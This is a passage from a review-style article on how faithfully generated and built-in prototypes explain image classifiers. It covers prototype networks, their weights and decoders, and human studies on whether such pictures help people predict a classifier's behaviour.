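The scale of the distance varies with the classifier, so only distances in the same row can be compared. The standard method's prototypes are about 6 to 15 times as far from real photos as those from *VITAL*. They are far from real photos even late in the network, where Inception-V1 had shown the best agreement. The mismatch is therefore not limited to old classifiers.

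The success of *VITAL* is less informative, because its search directly minimizes differences in activations. Sorting the activations also discards their positions, so a picture can have the right amount of eye, ear and fur in the wrong arrangement. Görgün and colleagues blame the loss of local detail for the unrealistic structure of some results, such as a Persian cat.

In another comparison, they mapped the features of prototypes and photos for five breeds of dog. Prototypes from an older method, DeepInversion, fell among the photos of the correct breed, although a person could hardly recognize a dog in these prototypes. Evidently, a prototype's features can resemble those of real photos, at least in one late layer, even when people can't tell what the prototype shows.

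A test with mushrooms shows why matching activations can also miss what the classifier relies on. Görgün and colleagues made two pictures for the class "agaric", one matching all activations equally and the other weighting each activation by its relevance to the class score. They estimated relevance by tracing the score back through the layers. The weighted picture concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe a trade-off between showing a whole object, which people understand easily, and being faithful to the classifier's reasoning.

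A low path similarity may not mean that a prototype is unfaithful to the classifier. A picture of the cap alone would leave units for stems and forest floors inactive, so it would probably score lower on a measure that treats all units alike. If the classifier ignores stems, that picture would still be more faithful than one that includes them. Weighting the units by relevance would make the check fairer to such prototypes, but the result would then depend on how good the relevance estimates are.

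Photorealism also doesn't ensure that a classifier will process a synthetic image as it processes real ones, according to *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026). The researchers trained InceptionV3, a later relative of Inception-V1, to recognize scenes. They used versions of Stable Diffusion, without guidance from the classifier, to make two synthetic counterparts for each of 793 photos. One was generated from a text prompt that listed the scene and the objects in the photo, and the other was a lightly altered version of the photo.

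They compared activations in the last hidden layer, which has 64 units. On average, 42 units responded more weakly to the pictures made from text than to the real photos, and 53 responded more weakly to the altered photos. The number of strongly active units differed less clearly. When the counts in a pair differed, the real photo had more strongly active units in 60% of the pairs with text pictures and 68% of the pairs with altered photos.

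Sen Sarma and colleagues also report a much more dramatic result. They selected the units that were highly active for a real photo, an average of 0.80 per photo, and found that an average of only 0.06 per photo were also highly active for the text picture. Because the units were selected for their strong response to the real photo, the text picture could at most match that count, and a lower one was almost inevitable. A second real photo of a similar scene would usually fall short as well, but the study did not include one.

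Image quality is another possible cause. The altered photos kept the layout of the originals but still showed the wider loss of activation, and some had visible distortions. Strongly blurring real photos also changed the activations, but mild blurring and moderate JPEG compression did not reproduce the full pattern. The text prompts may also have caused some mismatches, because the template called every scene an "interior" while several units responded to snowy mountains or skyscrapers. Experiments with another classifier, ResNet50V2, and a newer generator, FLUX.1, again found differences, but Sen Sarma and colleagues caution that the size and form of these differences may vary with the combination of classifier and generator.

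## When a prototype looks like one class and counts towards another

Activation maximization searches for a prototype after the classifier has been trained. Some classifiers instead learn their prototypes during training and compute their logits from them, so the prototypes certainly affect the decision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, argue for this design partly because it avoids the outside prior that a search needs to produce recognizable pictures. But a built-in prototype can still mislead, because the classifier uses a vector and a set of weights, and the picture users see doesn't show the weights.

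### Distances, weights and a decoder

In the network that Li and colleagues built, an encoder $f$ first compresses the image $x$ into a code. The network then computes the squared distance from this code to each of $m$ learned vectors, the prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$. A final layer multiplies the distances by weights and adds up the results for each class $k$:

$$s_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{kj} \, \lVert f(x) - p_j \rVert^2$$

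A softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The decoder, which plays no part in the classification, learns to rebuild images from their codes. It can also turn the prototypes into images because they lie in the same latent space.

Since a large distance means little resemblance, a prototype that counts towards a class has a strongly *negative* weight for it. The farther an image is from the prototype, the lower its logit for that class, so the network works by elimination. If each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others, the network picks the class of the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues usually let training set the weights, so the distance to any prototype can affect the logit for every class.

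Training minimizes $E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$, where the three $\lambda$s set the importance of each added term:

- $E$ is the classification error, measured by cross-entropy.
- $R$ is the average squared difference between an image and its reconstruction.
- $R_1$ is the average squared distance from a prototype to the nearest training code. It keeps every prototype close to the code of some real image, so that the decoder can draw it.
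- $R_2$ is the average squared distance from a training code to the nearest prototype. It spreads the prototypes over the data.

With pictures of cars, leaving out $R_1$ produced prototypes that didn't look like real images. Leaving out only $R_2$ produced some prototypes that were very similar to each other and didn't cover the data.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network with 15 prototypes and codes of 40 numbers classified 99.22% of the test images correctly. A similar network without prototypes or a decoder reached 99.23%. For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight was for the digit the picture resembled. One that looked like a 0, for example, had a weight of −25.66 for class 0. The exception looked like a 2, but its weights were −4.82 for class 7, −4.14 for class 8 and only −2.69 for class 2. Li and colleagues regard it as shared by the three classes,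 because the picture resembles a 7 with its tail hidden and an 8 with two endpoints joined. That reading is sensible, but it requires the weights, and someone who saw only the picture would call it a prototype of 2.

None of the four loss terms prevents this. $R$ only compares images with their reconstructions, $R_1$ and $R_2$ ignore the class labels, and $E$ depends only on the total for each class, not on how much each prototype contributes to it.

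### Why representative prototypes come out blurry

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, give each class a fixed number of its own prototypes and replace the plain autoencoder with a VAE. The classifier draws one code $z$ from the encoder's distribution for an image and compares it with each prototype $p$ by the similarity

$$\log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

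where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The value is high when the two are close and near zero when they are far apart. A linear layer turns the similarities into class scores.

The loss has three parts. The first is the classification error. The second combines the reconstruction error with a term that draws each image's codes towards the prototypes of its class, mostly the most similar ones. The third makes the prototypes of a class differ from their mean in perpendicular directions, because otherwise they tend to collapse onto the class centre. Without the term that draws codes towards prototypes, accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.4% to 58.8% and the decoded prototypes were poor.

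A prototype trained in this way sits near the middle of a group of similar images, such as white dogs on dark backgrounds. The decoder averages over the images that fit a code, so it blurs anything that varies within the group. The blur was strongest for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos whose classes are particularly varied. Gautam and colleagues see the blur as a sign that the prototype represents the group's true mean. An average of codes can fall in a gap between data points, but the VAE's regular latent space reduces that risk.

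The pictures were sharper with 20 prototypes per class than with 3, because each prototype covered a narrower group. Giving the reconstruction error more weight also sharpened them and brought out the whiskers in sketches of cats. Sharpness therefore depends partly on the designer's settings. In prototypes of celebrity faces, skin and hair were crisp but backgrounds were blurred, which Gautam and colleagues interpret as a difference in importance. But the backgrounds may have varied more, so blur alone is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the blurred part.

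A prototype assigned to a class may not belong there. The linear layer receives no information about which prototypes are assigned to which class. In a network that distinguished men from women with 98.2% accuracy, one of the 20 "male" prototypes lay among the codes for images of women. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it may help the network classify long-haired men, whom no other male prototype represented.

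### A clear zero that counts towards "other"

In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) stacked several prototype layers to examine mismatches between a prototype's appearance and the class it counts towards. The first layer works like the network of Li and colleagues. The second receives only the distances to the first layer's prototypes, compresses them into a new code and compares that code with its own prototypes. Later layers repeat the process.

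To draw a deep prototype, a decoder estimates the prototype's distances to the prototypes one layer down. An algorithm then finds the point that fits those distances, much as a GPS receiver finds its position from its distances to satellites. These steps repeat until the image decoder can turn the result into a picture.

A four-layer network reached 98.05% accuracy on MNIST. Its first-layer prototypes were clear digits, those in the second layer kept only rough outlines, and those in the third and fourth were almost indistinguishable. García-Cuesta and colleagues attribute this to features merging as the layers narrow. The drawing procedure may also contribute, because errors can accumulate from layer to layer and sometimes no point fits all the distances exactly.

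They next copied the deepest prototypes into a one-layer network and froze them, training only the autoencoder and the final weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the prototypes now looked like digits. They then repeated the experiment with random frozen vectors, expecting it to fail, but accuracy was again comparable and the pictures were sharp. They concluded that a prototype's numbers have little meaning by themselves.

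Prototypes that can't move can still decode to sharp pictures because the term $R_1$ can fall only if the encoder places some training images near each prototype, and the decoder then learns to draw images there. The prototypes' coordinates are arbitrary, so a sharp picture is no evidence that a prototype's vector captured anything during training.

The final experiment used only two classes, "zero" and "other", with equal numbers of images. (The "1" in the article's subtitle, *Can a 1 Look like a 0?*, stands for "other", not the digit one.) A four-layer network with four prototypes in its last layer had 99.48% accuracy, and two of those prototypes looked like clouds. A one-layer copy with the same frozen prototypes reached 99.83%, a gain of about four images in a test set of roughly 1,200. One of its prototypes was a clear zero, but the final weights assigned it 66% to "other" and 34% to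 "zero".

These percentages come from applying a softmax to the negated weights of one prototype. García-Cuesta and colleagues use them to define a normalized negative entropy score. If $q_k$ is the prototype's share for class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, its score is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k}{\ln K}$$

and the network's score is the average over its prototypes. A score of 1 means that a prototype counts towards a single class, and a score of 0 means that it counts equally towards all of them. For the clear zero,

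$$1 - \frac{-(0.66 \ln 0.66 + 0.34 \ln 0.34)}{\ln 2} \approx 1 - \frac{0.641}{0.693} \approx 0.075$$

A 90–10 split would score 0.53, so the zero's association with "other" is weak. The last layer of the ten-digit network, which García-Cuesta and colleagues describe as coherent and class-specific, scored 0.26 on average. A prototype that counted equally towards five or six of the ten digits would score about the same.

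The score also depends on the scale of the latent space. If you shrink all codes and prototypes so that squared distances are a fifth as large, and multiply the final weights by five, every logit stays the same. But the 66% becomes 96%, and the score rises from 0.075 to 0.78. Rescaling changes the size of this prototype's larger share but not the class it goes to, which is "other".

The score doesn't show whether that class is the right one, either. A zero that counted entirely towards "other" would score a perfect 1. A reviewer of the article by García-Cuesta and colleagues similarly objected that the score measures overall sharpness, not each prototype's faithfulness to a class. In the published version, García-Cuesta and colleagues accept that the score can miss individual inconsistencies.

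### What one weight does to a decision

García-Cuesta and colleagues suggest that such a prototype can act as a decoy, with the decisive signal for "other" anchored in a perfectly ordinary zero. The arithmetic of the final layer doesn't support this reading. A 66–34 split means that the prototype's weights for the two classes differ by $\ln(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.66$. If $d$ is the squared distance from an image to the prototype, the prototype adds

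$$-0.66\,d$$

to the log-odds of "other", meaning the logit of "other" minus the logit of "zero". This is nothing for an image exactly at the prototype and negative everywhere else. Digits other than zero mostly lie far from it, so the prototype makes the network *less* inclined to label them "other". The decisive evidence for that label has to come from the remaining prototypes.

A toy classifier shows how they can provide it. Let each code be a single number, with zeros at 0 and other digits at 2. Besides the odd prototype at 0, there is one at −1, also drawn as a zero, and one at 2, drawn as another digit. These two have ordinary weights and multiply the squared distance by +1 and −1 respectively. The contributions to the log-odds of "other" are:

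| Image | Odd zero at 0 | Ordinary zero at −1 | Other digit at 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A zero (code 0) | 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Another digit (code 2) | −2.6 | 9 | 0 | 6.4 |

The toy classifier gives the right class a probability of 95% for the zero and 99.8% for the other digit. Without the odd prototype, the probability would be the same for the zero and slightly higher for the other digit.

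The 12 test images whose codes were closest to the odd prototype fit this account. García-Cuesta and colleagues found that all were well-formed zeros, correctly classified. The prototype contributes little at such short distances, so the other prototypes determine the class. The images also suggest that the prototype's picture represents its part of the latent space accurately. Removing the prototype and recording which labels changed would have measured its influence directly, but the researchers don't report such a test.

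In the ten-digit copy with transferred prototypes, a prototype that looked like an 8 or a 9 counted mostly towards 0. The individual weights may mean even less here, because the network has 15 prototypes in a ten-dimensional latent space. When prototypes outnumber dimensions by more than two, different sets of weights give exactly the same logits. For example, if four prototypes lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, adding −1, 3, −3 and 1 to their weights for a class leaves the logits for every image unchanged. A prototype's weight can therefore change sign without affecting any prediction. The two-class network has too few prototypes for this, so the direction of its mismatch is real.

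Someone who sees the clear zero will naturally assume that closeness to it favours "zero", but the prototype's weights favour "other", and the 99.83% accuracy does not reveal the discrepancy. The prototypes in the 2025 experiment were frozen, so training couldn't correct a badly placed one, but Li and colleagues' prototype of a 2 shows that a similar mismatch can arise when prototypes are free to move. It is somewhat unclear whether the one weight matrix printed for the two-class experiment belongs to the four-layer network or to its copy.

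No one knows how often this happens. The July 2025 preprint of *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* called the mismatch a paradox "inherent to the architecture itself", which the published version softened to "potentially intrinsic". All the experiments used MNIST. One reviewer objected that such simple images can't support such a general claim, and that the code was unavailable.

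### Close in latent space, different to the eye

Even when a prototype's picture is clear and its weights favour the right class, the explanation depends on the claim that the classifier rates a new image as similar to the prototype. Users will take this to mean visibly similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* tested that assumption on ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are patches of real training photos, using classifiers that distinguish 200 bird species.

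In one experiment, researchers tried to make a prototype of a bird's head match another part of a photo, such as the stomach, better than it matched the head. They changed small areas of the photo by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. For each of 200 correctly classified photos, they tried this with the five most similar prototypes and counted a success if at least one then matched a different part best. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photos with one network and 93% with another. In the examples they show, the explanation changed but the predicted species stayed correct.

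The gap can also appear without tampering. The researchers trained networks on data in which the photos of 100 species were heavily compressed as JPEGs, as could happen when photos come from different sources. When they replaced a compressed test photo with the original, which looks almost the same to a person, its similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply. Accuracy on the full test set fell from 80–82% to 45–50% when none of its photos were compressed. The networks evidently relied on compression artefacts, but a user who saw two matching patches of feathers would conclude that the feathers mattered.

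Training on deliberately altered images cut the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photos from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other. Compressing random training photos from every species kept accuracy on uncompressed photos much higher, at 76–78%, and made similarities more stable, though not completely. But this remedy works only for artefacts that someone has already anticipated. In *Birds Look like Cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) also manipulated the prototypes themselves, and they warn of a false sense of security.

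### Prototypes that are never the closest

A display of a classifier's prototypes suggests that all of them matter. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, counted how many were never the most similar prototype for any training image, and called these "ghosted". The shares, averaged over five training runs, vary widely:

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
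| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 61.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 16.5% | 0% |
| STL-10 (larger photos) | 22.1% | 64.2% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 15.6% | 56.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 69.5% | 33.5% |

A ghosted prototype may lie where there are no data, in which case its decoded picture shows nothing that the classifier is given in use. It can still affect predictions if the classifier has a linear final layer, because that layer adds up all the similarities. A prototype that came a close second for every image would count as ghosted, yet it could contribute almost as much as the closest one. Gautam and colleagues describe ghosted prototypes as never used for prediction, which is too strong for these classifiers.

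Their alternative, KMEx, avoids both problems by changing the classification rule. It keeps the encoder of an already trained classifier, divides the codes of each class into clusters, and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. A new image gets the class of the nearest prototype, so a prototype can count only towards its own class. No prototype was ghosted on any of the seven datasets, and accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original.

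The drawback is that KMEx explains a new classifier. The new classifier can be as accurate as the original and still make different mistakes, so a company that keeps using the original has an explanation of a different model. KMEx also has no decoder, so it shows the user the nearest training image in place of each centre, which is an average.

### What it costs to tie the picture to the role

ProtoPNet projects its prototypes onto real training patches, so the pictures are certain to be realistic, but this may reduce accuracy if no training image represents its group well. In the 2022 comparison, ProtoPNet reached 67.8% on CIFAR-10, against 84.6% for ProtoVAE. In the 2023 study, which used a larger encoder, ProtoPNet reached 84.9% and ProtoVAE 83.0%, so projection need not cause a large loss of accuracy.

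Using real images as prototypes causes other problems. In the sketch dataset, five of ProtoPNet's ten "lion" prototypes were represented by the same uninformative drawing. Different images can also have nearly the same code, so the displayed image may have visible features that did not affect the match. When the prototype is a patch, users also need to know where in the new image the classifier found it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual heat maps are misleading, because the comparison draws on the entire image and not just the highlighted part.

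Another approach is to restrict the final weights. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, point out that with unrestricted weights the most similar prototype may not contribute most. Forbidding negative weights, as the bird classifier PIPNet does, isn't enough to prevent this. PIPNet's average weight was 14.1 for blue jay and 8.7 for green jay, so a blue jay prototype with a similarity of 0.50 would contribute slightly more than a green jay prototype with a similarity of 0.80.

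Saralajew and colleagues replace the weights with probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k b_{ck} \left[ r_{ck}\, d_k(x) + (1 - r_{ck})(1 - d_k(x)) \right]$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the probability that prototype $k$ is present in the image, and $r_{ck}$ is the probability that class $c$ requires it. The weight $b_{ck}$ is how much prototype $k$ matters to class $c$. The weights for each class add up to 1, and no prototype can contribute more than its weight.

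With this rule, a drawing of a zero can properly count towards "other". If $r_{ck}$ is 0, the absence of the zero is evidence for "other", and the user can read that from the number. In the digit study, by contrast, distance from the odd prototype lowered the log-odds of "other". The rule also requires the user to look at two numbers as well as the picture. Saralajew and colleagues concede that a deep network of this kind is at best partially interpretable, because nobody can see why two codes are close.

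Training could also require the classifier to assign each decoded prototype to the intended class. But a decoder can meet this requirement with unrecognizable pictures, as Schneider and Vlachos's did. Adding a reconstruction term prevents this, though it also brings back details that the classification may not need.

*This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoFlow, a classifier that needs no separate decoder because its network can run exactly backwards, so every code corresponds to one image. Each prototype is a Gaussian distribution over codes and, by design, can raise the likelihood of its own class only. Users can't tell from a single picture whether a blue jay prototype stands for a colour or a shape, but they may be able to tell by looking at several samples from the distribution.

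The encoder must be invertible, which rules out most existing classifiers. Exact inversion also doesn't guarantee a recognizable picture. Carmichael and colleagues mention an earlier invertible design whose prototypes looked like noise, so its designer showed the nearest real images instead.

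## What people conclude from synthetic prototypes

The case against generated prototypes also assumes that people think these images show what the classifier relies on for real inputs. Testing that assumption requires experiments on people, because measurements inside a network can't tell us how people interpret the images.

Such experiments often lump several outcomes together as "interpretability". Someone who looks at a generated picture of a lawn mower may like it, be able to name what it shows, and feel confident about how the classifier works, yet still be unable to predict what the classifier will do with a photo of a mower on concrete. The picture is meant to help people make such predictions correctly, but they can easily like and name a beautiful mower on a lawn even if the classifier responds only to the grass.

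### Choosing the photo that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues directly tested how well people could predict which images activate a channel in Inception-V1. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. The reference images were synthetic on some trials, made with the standard method from *Feature Visualization*, and real photos on others. The participant also saw two real photos, one from among the channel's strongest activators and one from among its weakest. They had to pick the strong one, and then learned the right answer.

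The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with real photos. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real photos than with synthetic images, and were very confident much more often.

In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% accuracy with synthetic images against 91% with photos. When people saw only one strongly activating image, which is how publications often present these pictures, accuracy fell to 64% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photo. Half of all guesses are right in this task, so if people either know the answer or guess, 64% accuracy means they knew it on only 28% of trials. By the same calculation, the earlier results of 82% and 92% mean they knew it on 64% and 84% of trials.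 People familiar with neural networks did no better than people who weren't.

Participants also rated how intuitive they found the synthetic images. The ratings varied greatly and were neutral on average, and a few people called the images exhausting to understand. Yet the same kind of image had helped people predict well above chance, so a researcher who collected only ratings would have underestimated their usefulness.

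The photos had an advantage because participants could match them to the test photos by overall resemblance. If a channel responds to grass and all nine reference photos show dogs on grass, someone who concludes that the channel detects dogs will still pick the right photo. Borowski and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because explanations are mainly about how a network treats natural inputs. It does fairly test whether people can predict responses to ordinary photos, but not whether they understand what causes those responses.

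### Predicting what happens when part of a photo is covered

If optimization isolates causes, as *Feature Visualization* argues, synthetic images should have an advantage here. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument. They took a photo that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more.

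Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images. The two lead researchers also did the task, to estimate the best performance to expect.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Lead researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Real photos | 67% | 73% |
| Five real, four synthetic | 67% | 68% |
| Real, blurred outside the key patch | 66% | 70% |
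| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than real photos. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried simple rules that ignore the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose patch hid the area with less contrast. The causal insight supposedly gained from synthetic images therefore raised accuracy about four percentage points above these simple rules.

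Participants who had seen synthetic images also agreed with each other least. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.33 among people who had seen real photos, 0.28 among those who had seen no reference images, and 0.14 among those who had seen synthetic ones. The synthetic images may have given different people different ideas about what the channel responds to. The researchers suggest that people use familiar, natural images more consistently.

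Both experiments tested channels inside the network, and their results apply only partly to whole classes. An internal channel has no name, so people have only the pictures to go on. But anyone who knows that an output stands for "lawn mower" doesn't need a prototype to tell which of two photos shows a mower, which makes the first task almost pointless for classes. The task with covered photos would still make sense, because people can't tell from the label whether hiding the grass lowers the score. They would know to keep the mower visible, though, so their accuracy without pictures would probably be above 60%, and a prototype would have less room to help. However, class prototypes may show more recognizable things than pictures of internal channels, so they could be more useful than these results suggest.

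### Pictures that people can name

Görgün and colleagues also tested their method, *VITAL*, on people, using pictures of classes and of internal units. *VITAL* matches a picture's activations to those of real photos. For an internal unit, these photos are crops from the training images that activate it most. The method also fades out areas that had little influence on the search, so the user sees less meaningless filler.

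The main study had 58 volunteers and three parts. In the first two, volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture matched its class name and how well a picture of an internal unit matched crops of real images that activate the unit. In both parts, *VITAL* received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as older methods. In the third part, volunteers described a picture of a class in their own words without knowing the label, and a text model measured how similar the description was to the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for *VITAL* than for the older methods. Even at the fifth percentile, *VITAL* scored close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

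The ratings measure roughly how much people like the pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that the class name gives away what each picture should show. The free descriptions are a stricter test, but they measure whether people can name what they see. No participant in these three parts had to predict what the classifier would do.

Asking people to name what a picture shows can even favour the less faithful picture, because a whole agaric is easier to understand than the version of *VITAL*'s picture that shows mainly what the classifier relies on.

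A smaller study with 42 people did test prediction, following the protocol of Zimmermann and colleagues with four classes and nine internal units of ResNet-50. For the classes, participants were right 100% of the time with *VITAL*, 93% with an earlier method, MACO, and 90% with the standard method. These percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, so *VITAL* beat the standard method by four answers, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. For internal units the scores were 95%, 89% and 87%, which is somewhat better evidence of an advantage.

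The standard method's 87% is far above the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for it, so these questions were probably much easier. The study also had no condition with real photos and none without pictures. For a class such as "tiger", people might have done just as well from the name alone.

Görgün and colleagues say that their pictures are not photorealistic and sometimes resemble paintings by Manet, but that people can still tell what they show. They see diffusion models as a promising way to make the pictures photorealistic, but caution that these models may add their own artifacts and make the pictures less faithful to the classifier. Ratings and free descriptions would not reveal this problem, because a diffusion model that made no use of the classifier and drew each class well from its name would score very well on both.

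### Real crops that people find unhelpful

Realistic pictures don't guarantee a useful explanation either. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two classifiers that have built-in prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The researchers showed 15 people prototypes from these classifiers for ten classes of everyday photos. All the prototypes were crops from real training photos. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether a prototype is present in the image.

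Participants guessed the class from its prototypes 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. But they judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's to be fully useful for identifying the class. A few good crops are apparently enough to identify the class when there are only ten to choose from, even if most add little.

ProtoTree's pictures may be faithful despite the 55%. A decision tree can reach a class because a prototype is absent. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained one on pictures of simple solids, and the path to one class depended on two prototypes being absent from the image. Someone who guesses the class from those prototype pictures alone will probably be wrong, even though the pictures accurately show what the network checked for. As with the clear zero that counted towards "other", the user needs to know how the prototype affects the decision as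 well as what it looks like.

### No idea, or the wrong idea

Users can wrongly predict what a classifier will do either because they couldn't interpret a synthetic prototype or because it misled them. Users who can't make sense of an odd picture usually know that they are uninformed. But users who see a mower on a realistic lawn may become sure that the classifier uses the grass, and they have little reason to check that belief even if it is false.

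Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose that people answer a yes-or-no question about the classifier, that a share $r$ hold the right belief and a share $w$ a false one, and that the rest guess. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \frac{1 - r - w}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r - w}{2}$$

An accuracy of 50% can mean that everyone is guessing, or that half are right and half are firmly wrong. The earlier calculation of how often people knew the answer assumed that $w$ was zero. An accuracy clearly below 50% is easier to interpret, because it means more people hold the false belief than the right one.

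Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, found both patterns. They created pictures of two kinds of abstract animal, built from blocks, that differ in leg position. They made colour and block shape also correlate with the kind of animal, but not background or posture. They then changed one attribute at a time to measure which ones their trained classifier relied on. Participants judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier.

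One group saw ordinary pictures from the dataset, sorted by the classifier's output. Another saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changes from one kind to the other. A last group saw highlighted regions that stood for concepts the classifier had learned. After exclusions, 192 people remained:

| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Highlighted concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
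| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but made them worse at judging the background. The classifier was an invertible network, so no separate generator had added anything to the pictures, but the background still shifted slightly as the animal changed. A separate network measured this shift at 0.045, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the relevant attributes. Twenty-one participants noticed the shift, and 12 of them wrongly concluded from the explanation that the background mattered. Few people who looked at sorted pictures made the same mistake.

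In fairness to those 12, changing the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's decisions, not much less than the 3.9% flipped by changing the block shape. Sixt and colleagues call the background irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction.

The group shown highlighted concepts averaged about 32%, worse than the 50% they would have got by guessing with no explanation. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and drew conclusions from highlights that didn't work that way. This shows that explanations can create false beliefs. But all three groups saw pictures in the same style, so the experiment doesn't show whether realism makes false beliefs more likely.

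### Plausibility, faithfulness and trust

The experiment that comes closest to varying plausibility alone used no pictures. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had people play a game in which they chose from five kinds of plant to feed a pack of aliens. A simple decision tree determined how the pack grew. After every second round, players learned which combinations of plants would have worked better. The same model produced two kinds of advice. One group saw the smallest change that would have helped, whether or not the resulting meal occurred in the model's training data. The other group saw only meals from the training data, which the researchers treat as plausible.

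Among the 74 players the researchers analysed, those whose advice suggested the smallest changes had significantly larger packs by the last two of the 12 rounds than those given plausible advice. The researchers had expected plausible advice to help more. Both groups found the advice about equally helpful, with average ratings of 3.70 for the smallest changes and 3.64 for plausible advice. They were also about equally good at saying which plants mattered.

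Kuhl and colleagues point out that restricting the advice to training data also moves it further from the player's last choice, which makes it harder to learn from. A newcomer to an alien zoo also cannot tell which meals are plausible. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a realistic picture affects someone who knows what mowers look like. It does show that a plausibility requirement can make an explanation less useful without anyone noticing.

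In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to estimate ages from photos with a model's help. Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate. Adding heatmaps had no significant effect on accuracy or trust, even when the heatmaps came from an inaccurate model or were random.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that when a classifier was right 97% of the time, faithful and random explanations both reduced trust compared with no explanation. When the classifier was right 76% of the time, users trusted it most with faithful explanations and mistrusted it most with random ones. People can apparently notice that an explanation makes no sense, at least in some settings, but a realistic prototype with an irrelevant lawn in it would give them no sign that anything was wrong.

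### Doctors and generated medical images

Doctors might catch a misleading picture because they know what real images in their field look like. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used two methods to generate counterfactual photos of the retina, in which a healthy eye gains signs of diabetic disease or a diseased eye loses them. The older method changes the photo using a classifier but no generator, and it sometimes hides disease under unnatural blood vessels. The newer one adds a diffusion model.

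Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the one generated image in a set of three. The ophthalmologists were right 90% of the time when the image came from the older method. The whole group was right only 36% of the time when it came from the diffusion model, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether eyes showed disease that needed a referral. They were right for 81% of real images and 78% of generated ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had chosen generated images that had already been mistaken for real ones.

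These results show that the images are realistic and that their lesions look like disease to specialists, but not that the classifier relies on those lesions, because the diffusion model had also learned from photos of diseased eyes. When the ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model alone, the lesions were often hardly visible. Convincing ones required a second, less accurate classifier, trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. A doctor who took the final image as an explanation of the ordinary classifier would be overlooking the two other networks that shaped it. The unnatural blood vessels, by contrast, would at least make the doctor suspicious.

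That kind of suspicion arose with *MiMICRI* (2024), a tool that recombines parts of heart scans to show what would change a classifier's output. The recombined scans helped medical experts reason about the model, but some were anatomically implausible. One expert objected that "you can manipulate the image but that's not what a real person looks like." The developers conclude that an explanation can itself introduce errors, and that nobody should present such images as real scans.

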